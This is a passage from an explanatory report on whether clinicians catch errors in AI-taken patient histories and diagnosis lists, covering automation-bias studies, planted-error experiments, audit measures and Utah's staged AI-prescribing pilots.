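Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes without it, a reduction of 28.7%. Help from staff made no significant difference. Timing started when the doctor and patient began talking, so it excluded the time spent on the report. Including that time reduces the saving from about 76 seconds to about 65. Patients also spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot beforehand, so their visits took longer overall. Basu describes the result as partly a transfer of effort from doctors to patients.

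The visits may have been shorter because specialists used the report efficiently. If it already covers how long the patient has been ill and which medicines she takes, the specialist can skip those questions and move on to the examination. But specialists may also have asked less than they should have. A doctor who assumes that the AI asked about fever may not ask again, and if the AI never did, the doctor could miss a kidney infection. Visit length alone can't show which explanation is correct.

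Some of the results favour the first explanation. Patients who had used PreA rated their doctors as more attentive (3.87 versus 3.36 on a five-point scale) and found it easier to communicate with them. But knowing they had used the chatbot may have raised these patients' ratings. Even patients who can tell whether a doctor seems rushed usually can't tell which questions the doctor should have asked.

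Other features of the trial make the second explanation hard to dismiss. As Basu points out, the consultations were already very short, and a four-minute visit probably doesn't contain many unnecessary questions. Specialists in the trial also saw about 15% more patients per shift than similar colleagues outside it, so they seem to have spent at least some of the time saved on additional patients. That comparison wasn't randomised, and the two groups of doctors may have differed in other ways.

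The trial didn't measure missed diagnoses, repeat visits or harm to patients, any of which would have helped answer this question. Sorin and Klang conclude that shorter consultations and fuller records don't show that clinicians identify the patient's main problem more accurately. Researchers could learn more by recording a sample of consultations and counting the relevant questions that the AI's report left unanswered. If doctors who had the report still asked most of those questions, the time saved probably came from not repeating questions the report had already answered.

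## Do clinicians catch the AI's mistakes?

A clinician who reads everything the AI collected may still miss its mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Language models may make this bias worse because fluent, confident wording can make an answer seem more reliable than it is, but the review found no study that had tested this directly.

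A clinician who accepts a wrong suggestion from the AI makes a commission error. For example, a 66-year-old man went to Nagano Chuo Hospital in Japan with abdominal pain. The software that took his history listed constipation as its fourth most likely diagnosis, and the doctor diagnosed constipation. Six days later, the patient turned out to have an obstructed bowel, which wasn't on the software's list.

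A clinician who rejects or overlooks a correct suggestion makes an omission error. At the same hospital, a 91-year-old man had a fever, a cough and back pain. The software ranked kidney infection third, but the doctor diagnosed an infection of the nose and throat, and the right diagnosis took a week.

Both cases come from *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients* (Kawamura, Harada and colleagues, 2022). The records don't show why either doctor went wrong. The first may have thought of constipation without help from the software, and the second may not have looked at the list. An omission error can also come from trusting the software too little, which is the opposite of automation bias.

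### Does a list of diagnoses help?

The hospital's software, AI Monshin, is the closest in this research to a modern AI intake tool. The patient types the main complaint on a tablet in the waiting room and answers about 20 questions, which the software chooses one at a time to narrow down the possible diagnoses. The doctor gets a summary of the history and a ranked list of ten conditions. The Japanese studies date from 2019 to 2021, before language models came into wide use. The accuracy of these lists is therefore weak evidence of how accurate current tools are, but the way doctors respond to a list has probably changed less.

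In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) gave 22 physicians 16 cases to diagnose. Each case consisted of vital signs and a history that AI software had taken from a real patient. The physicians had two minutes per case to write down up to three diagnoses. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, also saw the software's list of ten possible diagnoses. The researchers picked eight cases in which the list included the correct diagnosis and eight in which it didn't.

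The trial therefore compares the two main designs of intake tool. An answer counted as correct if the physician's three diagnoses included the right one.

| Cases | Correct with history and list | Correct with history only |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 57.4% | 56.3% |
| Eight with the right diagnosis on the list | 84.1% | 72.7% |
| Eight without it | 30.7% | 38.6% |

The list seems to have helped when it was right and done harm when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. But with only 11 physicians in each group, none of these differences was statistically significant.

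Physicians who saw the list missed the right diagnosis in 15.9% of the cases where the list contained it (omission errors). Physicians without the list missed the same diagnoses 27.3% of the time, so the 15.9% is better understood as the share of cases in which a correct list didn't help than as errors the software caused.

Harada and colleagues counted a commission error whenever every diagnosis a physician wrote down was a wrong one from the list. These errors made up 14.8% of all answers in the group that saw the list. The rate was 25% for interns and 9.4% for the most experienced physicians, but only three interns saw the list, so one or two people's habits could account for much of the difference.

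#### How much did the physicians copy?

A physician can also think of a wrong diagnosis on the list without the AI's help. To account for this, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021), from the same team, compared physicians' diagnoses with the list whether or not they had seen it. Among physicians who had the list, 70.2% of diagnoses matched an item on it, compared with 55.1% among those who didn't.

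In the eight cases where the list was wrong, 56% of the diagnoses from physicians who saw it were on the list, compared with about 41% of those from physicians who never saw it, so the list influenced roughly 15% of diagnoses.

The list had the least effect on the physicians' first choice (a difference of about 10 percentage points) and the most on their third (about 19 points). Some physicians with two ideas of their own may have taken a third from the screen. This is less worrying than replacing the first choice, because the first choice usually determines what care the patient gets. But the list did affect first choices, and a wrong one would put the woman with burning urination at risk.

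Most interns said they checked the list soon after reading the case, while most of the more senior physicians said they came up with their own diagnoses first. That habit might explain why the list influenced senior physicians less, but so might their greater medical knowledge, and the trial can't separate the two explanations.

#### A Swiss trial with real patients

A small trial in Geneva had a more favourable result. Schwitzguebel, Jeckelmann and colleagues (2019), in *Differential Diagnosis Assessment in Ambulatory Care With an Automated Medical History–Taking Device*, studied 59 patients with injuries or pain in the limbs, back or chest wall. Some of the trainee doctors read a report with the AI-taken history and a list of possible diagnoses before seeing the patient. These trainees named 75% of the conditions that a senior physician thought possible, compared with 59% for trainees without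 the report.

The software's own list included 73% of those conditions, along with about five wrong ones per patient. The trainees filtered the list, but not very well. They left out 10% of its correct suggestions and adopted 21% of its incorrect ones.

The Swiss trial tested a history and a list together against no software, whereas the Japanese trial gave everyone the AI-taken history and varied only the list. A plausible explanation for the different results is that much of the benefit came from the history, and both research teams suggest something similar. If they are right, a gap in the history could do more harm than a bad suggestion, and clinicians need to be at least as good at noticing gaps as at noticing bad suggestions.

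### Errors among patients who ended up in hospital

To study doctors' use of AI Monshin in ordinary practice, Kawamura and colleagues reviewed the records of 146 people who had used it at an outpatient visit and then had an unplanned hospital admission within 14 days. Doctors eventually confirmed a diagnosis for 138 of them, and the software had listed that diagnosis for exactly half.

Reviewers judged that the doctor had made a diagnostic error at the first visit in 16 of the 146 cases (11%). Errors were less common when the right diagnosis was on the list (five of 69) than when it wasn't (11 of 69), but the difference could be due to chance.

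Kawamura and colleagues report omission errors in 7% of cases and commission errors in 6%. The 6% comes from four patients whose doctor's first diagnosis was wrong but appeared on the software's list. One of them had bleeding from pouches in the bowel wall, which the software had ranked first, but the doctor diagnosed an infection, which it had ranked third. The case counts as both types of error, and a doctor who had accepted the software's top suggestion would have been right.

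More encouragingly, reviewers found no error in 58 of the 69 cases where the list lacked the right diagnosis. Doctors usually managed without the software's help. But they saw these patients in person and could examine them and order tests, which a clinician reviewing asynchronously often can't do. Of the 16 errors, reviewers found problems with ordering tests in 13, with the physical examination in nine and with the history in only four.

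The patients were also older and sicker than most telemedicine users, with a median age of 71. An earlier study of patients with unplanned admissions found errors in about 21%, compared with 11% here, but without a comparison group at the same hospital, we can't tell how much of the difference was due to the software.

### Experiments with planted errors

In ordinary practice, researchers can rarely tell whether a doctor got a wrong idea from the AI, so some have planted errors in the AI's output to see how clinicians respond.

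The largest effect comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The least experienced rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly.

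#### Wrong advice from a language model

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested written diagnostic advice, which is closer to what an intake tool produces. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into the advice for three of the cases.

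Physicians who got only sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who got some faulty advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The faulty advice also made physicians less likely to put the correct diagnosis first (76.1% compared with 90.5%). Physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

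Every physician in the trial had access to advice from ChatGPT, so the 14-point gap is between physicians offered good advice and physicians offered partly bad advice. Physicians with no AI might have scored somewhere in between, in which case part of the gap is help that the group offered partly bad advice didn't get, rather than harm. The trial scored reasoning and diagnoses, so it didn't directly count how many planted errors the physicians noticed. It does show that 20 hours of training doesn't make physicians immune to bad advice.

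The team later tested warnings. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 trained physicians used advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians without warnings (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9).

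That is a useful gain, but it would apply to intake only if the rating models had the full transcript. If a summary left out the patient's fever, three models working only from that summary could all give "bladder infection" a green light.

#### Faulty messages to patients

A 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* gives the clearest detection rate. Twenty primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area each reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the study, reports that the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average and that only one doctor dealt with all four.

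*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (Epocrates, 2025) describes a test in which 20 doctors handled AI-drafted patient messages, some with planted errors. The errors were either factual inaccuracies or omissions that could harm the patient. Between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to fix them adequately, and the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. So some doctors must have edited a faulty draft and still left the error in. A service that counts edits as evidence of careful review would therefore overestimate how many errors its doctors catch.

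In the same study, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. Those answers are understandable, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error, but a doctor's confidence in the tool is evidently a poor guide to whether the doctor catches its mistakes. All the doctors could meet the "read and reviewed" test in California's AB 3030 even if they missed the planted errors.

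#### A biased model in hospital medicine

The largest of these experiments tested the diagnosis of hospital patients, not intake. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to judge how likely it was that patients' lungs were failing because of pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The clinicians had the patients' symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays.

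Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased lowered it by 11.3 points, to about 62%. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over.

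Some clinicians also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray had led to the prediction. A biased model's heatmap could highlight something irrelevant, such as an elderly patient's thin bones, which should have been a warning. But accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with the heatmaps, and the small improvement over no explanation could have been due to chance.

This matters for intake tools that suggest diagnoses, because American device rules exempt some diagnostic software if a clinician can review the basis for its advice. Jabbour and colleagues show that clinicians may see the basis and still accept a bad prediction. But a heatmap is hard to interpret, and a line such as "kidney infection: fever, back pain" would be much easier to compare with the patient's answers and might work better.

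### Clinicians also reject good advice

Clinicians sometimes trust AI too much, but they also fail to use correct advice, so making them more suspicious would not be enough. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), physicians with access to GPT-4 did no better than physicians with conventional resources. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, according to *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a review of AI support in remote consultations by Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues (2026). GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. Some physicians may have dismissed its correct answers or asked it less useful questions than the researchers did.

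The same review describes an experiment on telehealth visits for sore throats in which the AI's advice was always correct. The 121 providers made better predictions with the AI than with the Centor score, a familiar checklist for strep throat. But they trusted some versions of the AI less than the checklist, and when using the AI they ordered more tests to confirm that patients did not have the infection. The average testing rate for those patients was 0.30 with the checklist and 0.45 or 0.51 with the AI, depending on the type of explanation it gave.

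Those extra tests were unnecessary in hindsight, but the providers didn't know that the AI was always right, and a throat swab is a cheap way to check. Calling the tests an error would be harsh. Still, if clinicians double-checked every suggestion, a service would lose much of the time the AI was meant to save.

Records from ordinary practice are harder to interpret. In 102,059 virtual primary care visits, clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. The clinician's own diagnosis was the standard of comparison, so the figures can't show how often clinicians were right to choose one outside the list. The Cedars-Sinai comparison can't show this either, because the physicians may not have seen the AI's advice. g-AMIE's reviewers did see the AI's advice, and their edits made more diagnoses worse than better.

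Clinicians who are more suspicious of the AI don't necessarily make more omission errors. In the Japanese trial, Harada and colleagues found no link between trust and omission errors, and physicians who said they didn't trust the AI made fewer commission errors than those who did (8.8% compared with 19.8%). The trial was too small to settle the matter, but it would be worth repeating because intake services need sceptical clinicians who still recognise good advice.

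### Catching a fact that isn't there

In nearly all these experiments, clinicians could have rejected the bad advice using information they had been given, such as the mammogram, X-ray or laboratory results. In the Japanese trial, one of the researchers checked that a reader could work out the right diagnosis from each of the 16 histories. That was sensible for a study of diagnosis lists, but it excluded histories that were missing crucial information.

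A clinician reviewing an AI intake may not have that advantage. The last two rows of the table show the woman with burning urination, whose AI summary mentions back pain but not fever.

| Study or case | What was wrong | What the clinician could check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Harada and colleagues | A list without the right diagnosis | An adequate history and vital signs |
| Qazi and colleagues | Wrong diagnostic advice | The written case and medical references |
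| Jabbour and colleagues | A biased prediction | Symptoms, examination, laboratory results and X-ray |
| Biro and colleagues | An inaccuracy or harmful omission in a draft reply | The patient's message |
| The woman's suggested diagnosis | Bladder infection ranked first | The summary, which has the same gap |
| The woman's history | No mention of fever | The transcript or the woman herself |

A clinician can challenge a wrong suggestion by comparing it with the history. If the summary said "fever and back pain" and the software still ranked bladder infection first, the clinician could see the contradiction. When the summary leaves out the fever, the clinician has to notice that it is missing. The back pain is a clue, but many omissions leave no clue as useful.

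The results on wrong suggestions are therefore most relevant to tools that give the clinician a differential diagnosis. They may carry over better to asynchronous review than to live visits. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) points out that most randomised trials have used written cases instead of consultations in progress. This limits what the trials show about how doctors behave while talking to a patient, but a clinician who reviews an intake hours later is also reading a written case.

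The message study is the nearest match for tools that only take a history, because some of its planted errors were omissions. Each of the four faulty drafts got past a similar number of doctors, so the omissions seem to have been about as hard to spot as the inaccuracies. But four drafts are very few, and a missing warning in a reply differs from a missing symptom in a history. A doctor can tell from medical knowledge what a reply should contain. The doctor also knows that a urinary history should cover fever, but can't tell from medical knowledge whether this patient had one.

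The error rates in these experiments may also affect the results. The researchers planted errors in four of 18 messages and in half of the cases in some trials. A good intake tool would make serious mistakes much less often, and a clinician who has read 200 accurate summaries has little reason to suspect the next one. Detection could therefore be worse in practice than in the experiments, though it could also be better because a missed mistake could harm a real patient.

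No published trial appears to have tested whether clinicians catch errors planted in an AI-taken history. Ba Srada and colleagues searched for studies of AI support in remote consultations up to August 2026 and included six, none of which ran such a test. Their search was small and had a broader purpose, so it could have missed a trial that did. The trial of PreA in two Chinese hospitals used real AI-taken histories but didn't plant errors in them, so it can't show whether the specialists would have noticed a missing symptom.

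Researchers could fill the gap with a study based on the woman's case. They could write a transcript in which the patient reports a fever, then randomly give each clinician a summary that includes the fever, leaves it out or says "no fever". Some clinicians would also get a list of suggested diagnoses. The researchers would record who opened the transcript, who wrote to the patient and who prescribed the bladder antibiotic. Comparing lists made from the full transcript with lists made from the faulty summary would show whether a suggested diagnosis helps clinicians notice the error or makes it harder to notice. The test needs the accurate summary because a clinician who questions every summary will catch every missing fever but will take about as long as one who had no AI.

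## What makes a clinician's review more than a signature?

A clinician's review protects a patient only if the clinician reads the record and also notices what is wrong with it. A simple formula combines the two steps to estimate how many serious intake errors still reach patients:

**errors that get through = N × e × (1 − r × c)**

N is the number of visits, e is the share of visits with a serious intake error, r is the share of records that clinicians read, and c is the share of errors in those records that they catch.

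As an invented example, suppose a service has 1,000 visits, and 5% of them contain a serious error. Its clinicians read 73% of the records and catch 60% of the errors in those. They catch about 22 of the 50 errors, and roughly half of the 28 that remain uncaught are in records nobody read.

Real services could do worse. The 73% review rate matches the Boston clinic, where clinicians reported no chance to review in 27% of surveys, but clinicians who have the chance don't always take it. The 60% catch rate is high compared with the message study, in which doctors missed two thirds of the planted errors. If clinicians still reviewed 73% of cases but caught only a third of the errors in them, 38 of the 50 errors would get through.

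### Which change helps most?

| Change to the invented service | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|
| No change | 28 |
| Clinicians read every record and still catch 60% | 20 |
| Clinicians catch 80% of errors in the records they read | 21 |
| The software makes half as many errors | 14 |
| Clinicians read every record but hurry, and catch 40% | 30 |

Halving the software's errors halves the number that get through, however good the review is. To get the same reduction through review alone, clinicians would have to read about 85% of the records and catch about 85% of the errors in them. That is a good reason to improve the interview first, and some improvements take little work. Better instructions and a reasoning step made one chatbot's histories noticeably more complete, although fewer gaps on a checklist may not mean proportionally fewer serious errors.

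The share of errors caught is the share of records doctors open multiplied by the share of errors they spot in those records, so a one-point increase helps more in whichever is lower. If doctors open only one record in ten, training them to spot errors will do little.

The last row shows a risk of requiring clinicians to open every record. Without extra time, they may read more records but notice less in each. In this example, reading every record is an improvement only if c stays above 44%.

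The formula treats "the record" as one document, but the fever of the woman with burning urination is mentioned only in the transcript. In her case, r should be the share of transcripts that clinicians open. The formula also assumes that clinicians are as likely to read a record with an error as one without. Clinicians probably look harder when a summary is worrying, but a summary that omits a red flag looks less worrying than it should.

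### The second chance in a live conversation

In a live visit, the clinician can still discover an error by talking to the patient. If she catches half of the remaining errors this way, the number left in the invented service falls from 28 to 14, the same reduction as from halving the software's errors. An asynchronous service gets this benefit only if the clinician writes to or calls the patient.

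Reading the summary could, however, make the conversation with the patient less useful. A doctor who hasn't read it has to take a history and might find 70% of the errors that way. A doctor who has read it may skip the questions it seems to answer. If reading catches 60% of the errors and the conversation then finds only 30% of the rest, 28% would still reach patients, compared with 30% when the doctor hasn't read the summary. With these invented figures, the review would achieve almost nothing. Clinicians therefore need to know which questions to ask even after reading the summary.

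### Changes to what the clinician sees and asks

Sorin and Klang want clinicians to be able to check an unclear phrase against the patient's own answer without reading the whole conversation. Clicking on "no fever", for example, could open the line where the patient wrote "I haven't taken my temperature". This takes seconds and should help with statements that the software has changed or invented, but no published study appears to have tested the proposal on AI intake. In the experiment with biased predictions, showing clinicians a heatmap did little to stop them accepting bad advice, so a link may not help much if clinicians don't question the phrase.

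Links of this kind would not help the woman, because a fever missing from the summary leaves nothing to click on. The software would also have to highlight any symptom in the transcript that the summary doesn't mention. A clinician who opened the transcript would then see the omission, and a count of highlighted symptoms beside the summary would give the clinician a reason to open it.

Neither link can reveal a question that nobody asked, so the summary also needs a short list of red flags for the patient's complaint, with "not asked" printed beside any that the interview skipped. In *AI clinical judgment is what AI chatbots still lack*, Lazarus (2026), a psychiatrist with kidney disease, describes asking the AI platform that was renewing prescriptions in Utah about his low iron stores. It didn't ask which medicines he took or whether he felt tired or breathless. It then recommended a doctor's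 appointment "given your symptoms", although he hadn't described any. One critic's test can't show how often this happens, but a doctor who received a summary of that chat would want to know that the AI hadn't asked about medicines.

g-AMIE's mandatory fields are a version of this idea, but no trial seems to have compared reviews with and without them. The list has to be short. If every summary shows 30 unasked questions, most of them irrelevant, clinicians will soon ignore them all.

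Asking the patient again is slower but catches more kinds of error. A clinician who asks the woman about fever will probably learn of it whether the AI failed to ask, misunderstood her or left her answer out of the summary. Asking again also catches changes since the interview, such as those that occurred between some Cedars-Sinai patients' chats and their video calls. Sorin and Klang recommend that clinicians confirm important details, but they don't want patients to have to repeat the whole interview just because the AI's output is hard to use. An asynchronous service could send two or three fixed questions before any antibiotic prescription. This would add a delay while the patient replies, and a patient who gave a wrong answer the first time may give it again.

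Tools that suggest diagnoses can also show the history first and reveal their suggestions only after the clinician has written down a diagnosis. Most senior physicians in the Japanese trial said they already worked in this order, but the better evidence for it comes from outside medicine. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos gave 199 people a nutrition task with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. People relied less on wrong advice when the design made them think before accepting it, for instance by having them decide first, than when it only explained the advice. They also liked the more effective designs least, so a service that chose its screen design by clinician satisfaction might remove this protection.

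### Time and pay

None of these changes works unless clinicians have time to use them. If a transcript takes four minutes to read, a clinician with 50 asynchronous cases a day needs more than three hours just to read them. In a live service, a physician who sees 45 patients in an eight-hour day, which is within the range reported for Care Connect's physicians, has less than 11 minutes per patient for reading, talking and writing.

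In a small 2015 study by Sokolovskaya and colleagues, five radiologists missed a major finding in 6 of 60 abdominal scans when reading at their normal pace and 16 of 60 when reading twice as fast. The effect may be smaller for intake, because a summary is easier to read than a scan, but no study appears to have tested this by varying clinicians' caseloads. A service could test it cheaply by planting the same errors on busy and quiet days.

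Pay affects how clinicians use their time. A doctor paid a flat fee per visit earns nothing extra for opening the transcript. A fee per prescription would be worse, because the doctor would lose the fee by sending the woman to hospital. US billing rules already let physicians who bill an office visit by time count minutes spent that day reviewing a history obtained separately. That history could plausibly be one taken by an AI, but the rule doesn't help a service that charges patients a fixed price.

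No trial seems to have tested paying clinicians to review AI intake. Paying by the minute could reward slowness. It would be safer to pay the same whether the clinician prescribes, asks another question or refers the patient elsewhere. Utah applies a similar principle to companies that let AI prescribe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the state writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by passing fewer cases to a human.

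### What a service can audit

A service that wants to know its own r and c has several sources of data, each with a weakness.

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time | Transcripts that nobody opened, or closed after three seconds | A long time may mean an idle screen |
| Edits | Where the software's text regularly needs correction | A doctor can fix the wording and leave the error |
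| Overrides | Which suggestions clinicians reject | The clinician may have been wrong to reject them |
| Planted test errors | The share of known errors that clinicians catch | A few tests give an imprecise figure, and clinicians may recognise them |
| Later outcomes | Harm that nobody noticed at the visit | Harm is rare, and patients may seek help elsewhere |

The easiest figures to collect are approval and edit rates, and they are poor measures of review. Imagine three doctors who each review 1,000 cases, 50 of which contain a serious error:

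- Dr A signs everything, for an approval rate of 100%.
- Dr B catches 30 of the errors and approves the rest, for a rate of 97%.
- Dr C misses every error and rejects 30 sound cases, also for a rate of 97%.

Only Dr B has protected anyone, but Dr B looks identical to Dr C and less efficient than Dr A. If the company advertises that doctors agree with its software 98% of the time, some of that agreement comes from a doctor who didn't check. Edit rates don't show whether a review helped either. Reviewers often edited g-AMIE's diagnoses, but they made more of them worse than better.

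Planted errors avoid this because the service knows the right answer. Airport security uses the same method, inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage to see whether screeners notice. A telemedicine service could add invented patients to the queue, some with accurate summaries and some with summaries that omit a red flag, and block any prescription written for them. If a doctor catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Disciplining a doctor over such a figure would be unfair, so the service would have to pool the results, and 400 tests across all its doctors would be informative.

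Estimating e requires a separate check with real patients, because tests with invented ones don't measure how often the tool fails in practice. A second clinician could interview a random sample of patients again and compare their answers with the summaries. Sorin and Klang propose other measures, including the share of patients' corrections that never reach the final summary and the time between a patient's report of an urgent symptom and the alert to staff. They also want results broken down by age, language and health literacy, since a good average could hide poor results for older patients.

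California's AB 2575, which was vetoed, would have given some protection to staff who overrode an AI. Without that protection, clinicians may take an audit of overrides as a warning not to make any. The service should have someone review a sample of overrides and a sample of approvals to judge whether each decision was right.

Later outcomes take the longest to measure but are the closest to what patients care about. For urinary infections, a service could message every patient after two days to ask whether they have improved, developed a fever or gone to hospital. It would need to follow up with those who don't reply, because a patient in hospital may not be checking the app.

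### What accreditors and health services ask for

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued voluntary guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It recommends that organisations set up formal oversight of AI tools, train staff, monitor the tools' performance after deployment and report safety events confidentially. Most of the audits above would fit under these recommendations, but the guidance is general enough that a hospital could follow it without knowing how many transcripts its doctors open.

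England's National Health Service is more specific about process. Under the safety standard DCB0160, an organisation that deploys clinical software must appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and write a safety case explaining how it controls them. The log should include the risk that an AI summary omits a symptom. The organisation would probably list the clinician's check as the control, and a good safety officer would ask for evidence that clinicians have time to make it. In its 2025 guidance on AI scribes, NHS England also expects clinicians to check the output before anyone acts on it. None of these documents sets a minimum share of errors that clinicians must catch.

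### Utah's staged review

Utah's pilot with Nolla Health, in which AI prescribes for acne, has an explicit plan for how much review each prescription gets, and the amount falls over time. The software assesses photographs of the patient's face and structured clinical data, then picks from preapproved topical treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

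1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out.
2. For 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews them daily afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review a sample every week.

Accounts differ slightly on when the second stage ends. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that it covers roughly the next 500 patients, which would end it at about the 600th patient. Becker's Hospital Review puts the end at the 500th.

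According to the state's FAQ, every prescription in these pilots goes out under the licence of a named physician, the "medical prescriber of record". From the second stage on, the software issues prescriptions before that physician has seen them, so the physician is in effect vouching for the protocol rather than the individual decision. In an ordinary intake service, a clinician who approves a case without reading it is doing much the same, but without saying so. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state's contract with Nolla, makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring the activities it permits.

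According to the FAQ, pilots move to lighter review "on evidence, not on schedule", and a tool ordinarily has to reach a set rate of agreement with the clinicians who check it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that in a sister pilot, Legion Health's software for renewing psychiatric prescriptions needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second.

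These thresholds are demanding for the software, but like any approval rate, they depend on the reviewer. A reviewer like Dr A would let a bad system through, while a careful one who objected five times would stop it. The state collects better evidence in some cases. In the Doctronic pilot, the company rates each disagreement by its risk to the patient, and an early update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported none above "minor-to-moderate risk". The state later changed the rules so that each group of medicines needs its own 250 prescriptions before review can loosen, which means a good record on one group can no longer speed up another.

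Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its software's recommendations in real cases. That would fall short of Legion's threshold, although disagreement doesn't always mean an error, since two doctors can reasonably choose different acne creams. Even if there are no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%.

The third stage is better at finding common faults than rare ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the software treats 200 patients a week and makes a serious error with two of them, while physicians check a tenth of the cases and catch 60% of the errors they see. The chance of finding at least one error is about 12% in a given week and about 71% over ten weeks, by which time 20 patients would have had the wrong treatment.

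Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects to designs like this because human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board also signed a letter to the state in April about their concerns with the Doctronic pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state now discusses new proposals with a working group from the board.

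In the pilots' favour, Utah requires monthly reports, publishes the agreements that specify their contents, and is legally required to audit the companies. Nolla's patients also have weekly check-ins, so the company should hear about treatments that fail. An ordinary intake service may involve a clinician in every case without collecting any of this information.

Reviewing prescriptions a day late is tolerable for acne because the wrong cream seldom does serious damage overnight. Fadul told KSL that he also sees promise for AI in treating urinary tract infections. But if a clinician reviewed the case of the woman with a fever and back pain the next day, the infection could already have reached her blood.
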